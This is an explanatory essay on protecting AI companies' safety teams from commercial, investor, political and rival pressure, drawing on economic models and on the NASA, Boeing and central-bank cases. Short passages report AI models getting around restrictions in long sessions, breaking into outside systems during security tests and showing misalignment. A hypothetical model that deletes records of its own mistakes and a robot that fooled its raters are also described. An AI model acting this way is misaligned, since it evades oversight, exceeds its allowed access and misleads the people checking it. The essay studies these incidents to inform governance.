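# Insulating AI companies' safety work from commercial and outside pressure

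## Safety programmes inside AI companies and who puts pressure on them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. These companies also employ people to work on the models' safety. Some do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Others test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards against misuse. A company's safety programme consists of these people and the budget, computing power and procedures the company devotes to their work.

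Safety staff work for the company whose products they examine. It pays them, owns the machines they run experiments on, and often decides what they may publish. If they find that a model is unsafe, the company may lose a launch, a contract or its lead over a competitor. Companies and their critics have therefore proposed or tried protections for safety work, including unusual forms of control over the company, separate teams and budgets, authority to block a release, written promises to pause, rules on what staff may disclose, and outside assessors.

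### What the staff do and what they need

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safety work by the stages of a model's life. During research, engineers keep a new model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that should stop it from reaching other systems. When the company's own employees start using the model, safety staff test its alignment and monitor its behaviour. Once customers have it, safety staff must also prevent misuse and catch misbehaviour on a large scale. Further procedures cover the response to incidents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

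Much of this safety work leads to advice on whether and how to release a model. Most frontier companies tie that advice to a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a problem found by staff led the company to change its safeguards. Staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and they saw it get around restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed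 some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity and restored limited access. This is the company's own account, and the replay covered only a small set of situations.

Work like this requires several things that only the employer can give. Staff need access to the unreleased model, enough skilled colleagues to make sense of what it does, time, and a hearing from someone with the power to suspend access. They also need compute, the processor time used to train, run and study AI models, and for this they compete directly with the rest of the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that puts 50 per cent of its compute into research on stronger models, 45 per cent into serving customers and 5 per cent into safety research. The percentages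 are assumptions, not measurements of any real company, but the conflict exists whatever the split, because a chip being used for safety research is not earning revenue or improving the next model at the same time.

### Why most of the work happens inside the companies

Universities used to be able to do this kind of research on equal terms with companies. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a handful of graphics processors was enough to train a language model less than a decade ago, but a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that development costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, and the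 research group Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Companies also pay more. Transformer put the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

More money for universities would not solve the whole problem, because the leading companies also have stronger models in house than the ones they sell. Even the same model may run under different conditions inside a company. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies had not always switched on internal safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) sets his remarks beside Anthropic's admission that its models had been running without the safety monitoring applied to public versions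 when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. An outsider who studies only the public product will miss such problems.

Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Non-profit organisations such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research do safety research without a product to sell, but such organisations rely on a fairly small group of donors.

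*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) frames the resulting problem as whether universities and public-interest researchers can still test a company's claims without relying on that company. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had similar worries. One objected that much of the evidence comes from companies with business reasons to make their models look robust. The same study stresses how much companies have to offer in research talent and in data from large-scale use. Both points seem right, so moving the research elsewhere is an incomplete answer, because a team outside the company is free of its managers but loses much of what it needs to study the newest models.

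### Where the pressure comes from

A smaller budget or an earlier launch date can have much the same effect as ordering a researcher to change a result, and the people responsible may never have met the safety team.

Investors can put pressure on AI companies because the companies need money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. OpenAI has filed preliminary papers for its own listing but has delayed it. A listing lets investors react faster. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that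 he expected the share price to respond to safety decisions that hurt profits, which would give shareholders a reason to complain. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a harder test than a promise is whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target.

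Listing also works in the other direction, because a public company has to disclose more. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a law professor, Stavros Gadinis, who thinks this incentive for openness could matter as much as Anthropic's special governance. The company's prospectus, the document it had to file for investors, already discloses some awkward facts, including that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

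Product deadlines are partly a result of financial commitments. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Customers, however, can cut their usage quickly. A company in that position badly needs to release its next product on time. Testing tends to come late in the schedule, so if training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time.

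Rivals also put pressure on the release schedule from outside. By early 2026 one or another of the leading companies was releasing a model every couple of months, and Amodei has said that a company that sat on the sidelines was "just going to lose" and would cease to exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in the week of Anthropic's listing that the companies were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and that this was bad. Competition can also weaken safeguards on products already on sale. In an interview with Ortutay, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked whether American companies would rethink their guardrails as they lose ground to freely available Chinese models that answer almost anything.

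Large customers apply pressure through contract terms, and government customers have other tools as well. Anthropic rejected a condition that the US military could use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned them of possible "political backlash" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over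 AI safety*).

Governments can slow releases too, which should in principle give safety staff more time. But in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky predicted that government control over release dates would lower AI companies' valuations.

Public campaigners mostly want more caution. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Campaigners have no vote on a release, but they can damage a company's reputation and perhaps its ability to hire people who care about safety. Their pressure could also distort research if managers moved staff towards whichever danger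 was in the news.

Employees' own shareholdings are the last source of pressure. NPR reported an estimate that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, and staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. A safety researcher who holds shares may lose money by recommending a delay. Tallarita thought that such stakes could influence how staff approach risk. This prediction is based on incentives, and no particular decision supports it yet. But a rule that stops investors from interfering with the safety team would not address this pressure.

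### What pressure can change

Pressure can affect which questions safety staff study, what resources they get, what the company reports, and whether findings change its decisions. A safeguard that protects one of these may not protect another.

Pressure on the choice of research questions is probably the hardest to observe, because a study that never began leaves no record. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" and that colleagues still had room for research without a commercial use, though he suspected this was harder now. Another former employee described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers before publication, mostly out of concern for appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to take on, since few want to spend months on a paper they expect the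 company to hold back.

Changes in resources leave more of a record. A company can let its researchers study whatever they like and still shrink their work, by lending their chips to product teams during a busy quarter or by not replacing people who leave. Someone with access to the accounts could see this, but outsiders generally cannot unless the company publishes the figures.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI would be was much lower than the bar for discussing its downsides. This is thin evidence, since it is an anonymous account from one company. OpenAI does release some unflattering results. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. But the framework is voluntary, and readers cannot tell from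 six reports how many cases went unpublished.

A safety team can have freedom, money and permission to publish without its results changing what the company does. Safety results did change OpenAI's decisions when it suspended its long-running model. In another case, reported by the journalist Alex Heath and quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Altman told Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and the company stopped training its Astra model for two weeks. Both decisions came during training or internal use. A delay just before an announced launch, with customers waiting, would be a harder test of a safety team's influence.

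### Insulation and accountability

Insulation is any arrangement that stops people with a commercial or political interest from steering safety work or overriding its findings. Accountability is the duty to give information and reasons to someone outside the programme who can judge them and impose consequences.

Some arrangements are meant mainly to insulate safety work from pressure, and these start at the top of the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also lists the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of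 the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions.

Other arrangements mainly provide accountability. An internal audit unit checks whether the company's own controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works on the company's premises or within its systems and has access to non-public information.

A company can have either quality without the other. Suppose it has announced that it will release a new model in two weeks, and its safety team discovers that the model sometimes deletes records of its own mistakes on long jobs.

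In the first scenario, the team has a guaranteed budget, product managers may not contact it about the launch, and its head alone decides whether the model is ready. She concludes that the fault is too rare to matter and lets the launch go ahead. Her estimate comes from tests much shorter than the jobs customers will run, but she does not have to explain it to anyone, and no one outside the team sees enough to notice the error. Because the team is insulated but not accountable, nobody can correct her decision, and nobody could have corrected it if she had blocked the launch for an equally poor reason.

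In a different company, the team must report in writing to the board and to an outside assessor. Both may question the staff, and the board can dismiss a manager who misleads it. But the head of product controls the team's compute and its members' bonuses. The team asks for ten days of testing and he allows two. In that time the fault appears once and the staff cannot reproduce it, and they report both facts. The directors ask sensible questions, receive truthful answers and approve the launch. This company has accountability without insulation. Further questions would not have helped the directors much, because the head of product had already prevented the tests that might have changed their minds.

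## Why business incentives can distort safety decisions

The head of product who cut testing from ten days to two was not necessarily careless or dishonest. He may have thought the model was safe enough, and if the company judged him by launch dates, he was doing his job. The argument for insulation starts from the fact that ordinary incentives can lead sensible managers to take risks that everyone else would rather they avoided. Economists have described several ways this happens.

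### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose a company can release a new model now or spend two more months testing and repairing it. (The figures here are invented.) Waiting would cost the company $0.6 billion in lost sales, but it would also lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the delay would prevent $1 billion of damage, so it is worth more to society than it costs. But the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. The rest would fall on people who had no say in the release. The delay is therefore worth only $0.2 billion to the company, which is less than the lost sales, so it releases the model now.

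More generally, let *c* be the cost of the delay, *H* the size of the harm, *d* the cut in its probability and *s* the share of the harm that the company bears. Waiting benefits society when *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, but it benefits the company only when *s* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. With the figures above, the delay benefits society if it cuts the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points and the company only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.3 points, so their interests conflict between those two values.

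Society loses less than $0.6 billion if customers buy from a rival during the delay, but it may lose more if they go without something valuable. The company's share of the harm depends on the size of the disaster, because no company can pay out more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion can bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss and a hundredth of a $10 trillion loss, so its incentive to prevent a disaster is weakest, relative to the harm, for the worst ones.

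*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) makes the general version of this argument, though it does not try to measure how much of the risk AI companies bear. It also describes a "dangerous valley", in which safety work makes a model safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for society. Suppose another model would earn its developer $3 billion and bring no benefit to anyone else. If the developer again bears a fifth of the damage, it will release the model once the chance of a $1 trillion disaster falls below 1.5 per cent. Society would want the chance below 0.3 per cent. A safety team that reduces the chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent has done good technical work, but the developer will now release a model it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, imposing an expected $8 billion of damage on outsiders.

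Insulating the safety team can keep pressure from corrupting its estimate, but it doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Even with an honest estimate, a chief executive who counts only the company's money will still release. To change the decision, someone has to count the other $0.8 billion, such as a director with a duty to the public, a court that makes the company pay, or a regulator. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block a release that is riskier than society will accept.

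### Work that is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that many employers pay fixed wages, even when they could measure and reward output, because most jobs contain several tasks and a reward for one draws attention away from the others. They cite critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, who feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

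In a two-task version of the model, a worker divides time between speed and care, and an extra hour on either is equally tiring. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate *a* for measured speed and rate *b* for measured care. If *a* is higher than *b*, every extra hour goes to speed. If nobody can measure care, *b* has to be zero, and any positive *a* shifts effort from care to speed. An employer who needs both may then do best to pay a flat wage, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Noisy measurement is another reason for weak incentives. A bonus that depends partly on luck exposes the worker to risk, and the employer must pay extra to compensate. In the model this premium is ½*ra*²σ², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

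AI companies can easily measure launch dates, revenue and benchmark scores, but not the disasters their safety teams prevent. Guest and colleagues give this as one reason to expect companies to underspend on reducing large risks, since users quickly report whether a model is useful, while the worst failures may depend on rare circumstances that no test reproduces. Paying safety staff by the number of tests they complete would give them a reason to run many easy ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar problem in schools, where a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

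Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and attach strong incentives only to the first. On this reasoning, a company should not ask the same manager to hit a launch date and to certify that an AI model is safe, and it should be wary of tying safety researchers' wealth to the share price. But this remedy assumes that the tasks can be separated, and AI engineers often do product work and safety work at the same time. For example, Guest and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can both improve the model's summaries and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

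### Promises that become expensive

A company might accept all this and promise in advance to act differently. Suppose it announces in January that it will delay any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise is worth $0.3 billion because it attracts cautious customers and recruits. The company puts the chance of a failed test at one in ten. If that happens, keeping the promise will cost a net $0.4 billion, as in the release example, so the expected cost is $0.04 billion. The company therefore expects to gain by making the promise, and the chief executive sincerely intends to keep it.

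In September the model fails the test. The company has already received most of the benefit of its promise, and it now faces the original choice between spending $0.6 billion and gaining $0.2 billion. It will release the model unless breaking the promise would cost more than $0.4 billion in lost trust, lawsuits and resignations. The temptation is stronger if a rival is about to release a similar product.

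Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard analysis in 1977. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, then find that a little extra inflation would raise employment once workers and firms have agreed wages based on that promise. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation without gaining jobs. A remedy must either raise the penalty for breaking the promise or give the decision to someone who does not have to find the $0.6 billion.

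Commitments can also fade without a single moment of temptation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003), part of the official inquiry into the loss of a US space shuttle, predicted that the memory of the accident would make all of NASA scrupulous for a while. "That energy will inevitably dissipate over time," the board wrote, adding that NASA's history had already shown such a decline. The board wanted organisational changes because it did not expect good intentions to last.

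### Why size and length matter

These pressures affect a large alignment effort more than a small one, because a large effort has more resources that other people want. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on compute, few managers will try to take the $1 million worth used by two researchers, because it is too little to rescue a late product. But a programme that uses $2 billion is an obvious source of chips when a launch runs short.

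The longer a safety project runs, the more likely commercial pressure is to disrupt it. Suppose that each quarter there is a one in twenty chance of a crisis that leads managers to divert the project's resources. A three-month study then has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its resources throughout, while a five-year programme, which spans twenty quarters, has about a 36 per cent chance. Over five years the company may also change its chief executive, sell shares to the public or lose its lead, and each of these changes the people or the incentives behind its original promise. The benefits of long research arrive late and are hard to measure, so they carry little weight in a quarterly review.

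A safety programme with hundreds of staff has some protection, because it has senior people to speak for it and closing it would make news. This probably protects it better from being closed than from losing a few chips and a few staff each quarter.

### NASA's separate engineers

NASA has a two-decade record of trying to separate technical judgement from schedules. The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the damage. According to Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*, the investigators found that pressure to keep to the launch schedule without adequate resources was one of the contributing factors.

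When the shuttle Columbia was lost, NASA had safety offices, but the projects they checked also paid for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation and did not. It called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

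NASA first did this by giving "technical warrants" to individual engineers. Each warrant holder had authority over a system, such as the orbiter, or over an engineering discipline. Warrant holders drew their funding from a headquarters pool, did not report to programme managers, and had equal authority to those managers on questions of human safety. Soon, in 2006, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the ordinary engineering departments at NASA's centres. Those departments and the programmes still had separate chains of command, which met only at the top of the agency.

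Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, defended separating programme management from engineering. He argued that programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly, and that one of these aims will always dominate if both groups answer to the same manager. His example was the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006. The programme side decided to launch, but the engineering and safety side appealed because foam might again come off the fuel tank. The appeal went up to Griffin, then head of NASA, who was responsible for the schedule as well as the crew. He approved the launch and the crew came home safely, though a single safe flight cannot show who was right about the risk.

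The separation did not end the problem. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, released the agency's investigation in February 2026 and found the leadership failures more troubling than the faulty hardware. He said advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds", as quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported his view that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASA listed "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" among the causes.

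NASA still had separate technical authorities in 2024, but these were not enough to keep enthusiasm for the programme in check. The agency did eventually decide that Starliner was unsafe for the return journey and brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts waited more than eight months for another spacecraft.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

An AI company's safety staff have much in common with a group of Boeing employees who worked on the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. These employees are supposed to represent the regulator, but the manufacturer pays them. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed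 346 people.

In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work on behalf of the FAA. Of more than 520 respondents, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had experienced it more than once. They cited heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between their work for the FAA and their role as Boeing's own experts. A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee published the findings in its *Final Committee Report*. Representatives DeFazio and Larsen, who led the inquiry, added that 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Boeing's chief executive instead pointed out that 97 per cent understood how to report it.

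The survey measured perceptions at one company at one time, and it does not connect the pressure to any particular decision about MCAS. The committee's majority staff, who wrote the report, were also harsh critics of Boeing. But the report documents a financial reason for the pressure. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the new model and its predecessor interchangeably. Boeing made avoiding simulator training for pilots a design objective. The committee found that Boeing left out one safety feature, a second way of calculating airspeed, partly because it might have made such training necessary. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

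Boeing later reorganised the management of its delegated staff. An expert panel concluded in 2024 that this had "decreased opportunities for interference", as quoted by The Air Current. But some of the delegated staff the panel interviewed doubted that they could report safety problems openly and without retaliation, according to the FAA's published summary. Senator Cantwell's office said in April 2024 that interference was still occurring. A new reporting line can apparently reduce pressure on staff without persuading them that it is safe to speak up.

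### Central banks

Independent central banks are the best-known answer to time inconsistency. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, uses the US Federal Reserve as an example. A president who controlled it could stimulate the economy before each election and leave the damage for later. To prevent this, its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest from government securities rather than congressional appropriations. Caputo thinks AI companies could give their safety teams similar protections.

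In a 1985 model by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, society does better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, because people then believe the promise of low inflation. But Rogoff also found that this dislike should have a limit, because a banker who cares only about inflation will respond badly when, for example, an oil shock throws people out of work. The equivalent in an AI company would be a head of safety who is more cautious than the public but still gives some weight to the harm delay can cause.

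Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the most famous evidence for central bank independence in 1993. They compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and that their growth and unemployment were no worse.

Other economists soon questioned whether independence had caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial sector tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank, because banks dislike inflation and lobby for a central bank that will fight it. On this view, a law granting independence achieves little where nobody influential wants low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared a larger group of countries and accounted for differences such as openness to trade, political stability and public debt. They found that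 independence explained little of the variation in inflation. Similarly, if an AI company with an insulated safety team has a good record, the cause may be the founders' concern about safety, which also led them to create the team.

Governments publish inflation figures every month, so anybody can see whether an independent central bank is doing its job. No such figure exists for the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. A safety team would therefore find it hard to be both insulated and accountable, as a central bank can be.

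### An early argument for insulating AI projects

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes an early and unusually demanding case for protecting AI work from outside interests. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, and he wrote the document in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky graded performance on each dimension as "token", "improving" or "adequate", in ascending order, and added higher grades for some dimensions.

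| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Opponents of alignment work do not control the project | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff may keep some findings unpublished, at some personal cost | Everyone accepts secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
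| Common good commitment | Leaders talk vaguely about sharing the benefits | Leaders commit explicitly to humanity's long-term good and put avoiding disaster first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders see that AI will not automatically obey, and have hired people to work on it | A technical lead with proven insight into alignment has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and compute to attract more | A lead of about two years over everyone else |

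Several of these requirements insulate safety work from commercial and outside pressure. To count as "improving" on command, a project needs a contract that gives control of its intellectual property to a group that understands alignment rather than to the board. At the "adequate" level, the board would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to give the system away. A lead over rivals gives the project time to work on alignment. Yudkowsky expected at least a year in which a project could build a dangerous system but not yet align it, and in which anyone in a hurry could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. He also thought that one weak part undermines the whole project. For example, merging a project that has adequate secrecy with a leakier one produces a leaky project.

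Yudkowsky's standards follow from that forecast, so a reader who expects slower or more forgiving progress will find many of them excessive. The standards also leave accountability almost entirely to the character of the people in charge. Yudkowsky considered the alignment mindset the hardest requirement to meet, partly because people who lack it cannot recognise it in others. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible third. A board or a government could not have checked whether he was right about who understood the problem in 2017.

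### Does commerce help safety?

Commercial pressure can also favor safety, because customers pay for models that do what they are told. Guest and colleagues accept that companies have strong commercial reasons to do alignment research, since a better-aligned model is usually more useful. In the release example, suppose that the two months of repairs also made the product more reliable, and that customers would pay an extra $0.5 billion for it. The delay would then be worth $0.7 billion to the company and cost $0.6 billion, so the company would wait even if its safety work were not insulated from commercial pressure.

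How much business incentives distort safety decisions depends on whether customers notice a fault and whether it harms them. A coding assistant that deletes files will lose its users, but a model that helps one customer in a million build a weapon may still satisfy the rest. Some faults look like success. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, so that the people rating it believed it had grasped the object. Customers can also want the wrong thing. Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, yet Southwest's contract gave Boeing a financial incentive to deliver an aircraft that needed little new pilot training. Companies are therefore likely to fund a good deal of alignment research for commercial reasons, but to leave gaps where the harm is rare, hidden or borne by people other than their customers.

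Another objection is that companies learn about safety by putting models to use. OpenAI's existing tests missed the ways its long-running model got around restrictions, and the company discovered them only after staff had started using the model. Guest and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released to the public in 2023 with obvious alignment faults that known methods could probably have reduced. They think the release may have been good for the world because it made many people aware of the problem and did little damage.

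If companies learn lessons like these from early release, delay can also make later models less safe. Suppose the lessons from releasing two months sooner would cut the risk from later models by 0.05 percentage points, a reduction worth $0.5 billion to society. The net safety benefit of waiting falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, which is less than the $0.6 billion cost, so the company is right to release. Nobody knows the true figures, and a company that wants to launch will be inclined to put a high value on the lessons. The objection is most persuasive for faults that appear early, do limited damage and can be fixed. It supports releasing a model to a few users first, on terms that let the company withdraw it. It is much weaker for failures that are irreversible the first time they happen.

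Critics can also say that an insulated team may be bad at its job. Separate funding, for example, would not have taught anyone at NASA how foam damages a wing. Protection can make matters worse if it keeps a weak team in place or cuts a good one off from the engineers who know the system best. Caputo concedes that safety staff who put up obstacles would slow a company down and take resources from useful products.

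A protected team may also ask for too much caution. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that a worker who owns a machine may use it too cautiously, for the same reason that a worker on piece rates may wear it out. A safety team that bears none of the $0.6 billion cost of delay has no reason to stop at the delay society would choose. It might hold back a model for two months to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a reduction worth only $0.1 billion.

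Insulation also doesn't ensure that safety work serves good aims. Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal" problem, in which better alignment makes an AI system more useful to whoever controls it, including someone who intends to misuse it. A government planning mass surveillance would want an obedient system, so it would have good reason to protect the researchers building it from interference. Secure funding and honest findings could then help those researchers build a system that leaves the people under surveillance worse off.

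## Boards, trusts and special shares

Even a well-protected safety team depends on the people who control the company. If those people answer only to investors, they have little reason to consider harm to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given much control to people whose job is to protect a public mission. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to do the same but failed.

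### Separating votes from profits

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Shareholders elect the directors, who can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Whoever has invested the most money therefore usually has the most control. But founders can separate votes from profits in the company's charter, the legal document that sets out its shares and its board. Suppose a founder creates 1,000 shares, keeps 100 that carry votes and sells 900 that do not. She gets a tenth of the profits and elects the whole board. She could also give the votes to a charity or a trust that receives none of the profits.

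Technology founders often keep control by issuing more than one class of share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did so. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors therefore do not always lose by giving up votes. But the figures don't show that founder control made these companies do better, because the companies that investors most want to own can most easily insist on such terms.

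Public benefit status mostly widens directors' legal discretion over what they may take into account. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk, who offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other interests against the price. However, experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The listed public benefit corporations that might serve as precedents, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

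Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also limits who can sue directors over how they balance these interests. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person injured by an AI model might sue for the injury but could not sue the directors for failing to weigh her interests.

Legal control has practical limits too. Directors can replace a chief executive, refuse a merger or change a budget, but they cannot make employees stay, force a supplier to lend the company money, or act on a problem that nobody tells them about.

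### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought separate control after they had sold the company. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014 for about $500 million. The founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but Google never published a list of its members. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had negotiated for years for more autonomy, and that Google had ended the talks. Among other ideas, the founders had considered a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. They thought that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Parmy Olson, who wrote the article, describes the founders' plan for a "global interest company" in her 2024 book *Supremacy*.

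Google had little reason to agree, because it owned DeepMind outright, was paying for its losses and wanted its technology. The founders could argue or resign, but they had no votes to bargain with. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the Gemini models that Google sells.

Google DeepMind's stated mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares this with the similar missions of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike those companies, Google DeepMind has no non-profit or trust above it responsible for enforcing the mission. Google's management has some protection from investors because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. This lets them put safety ahead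 of profit but does not require them to. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it had no legal force there.

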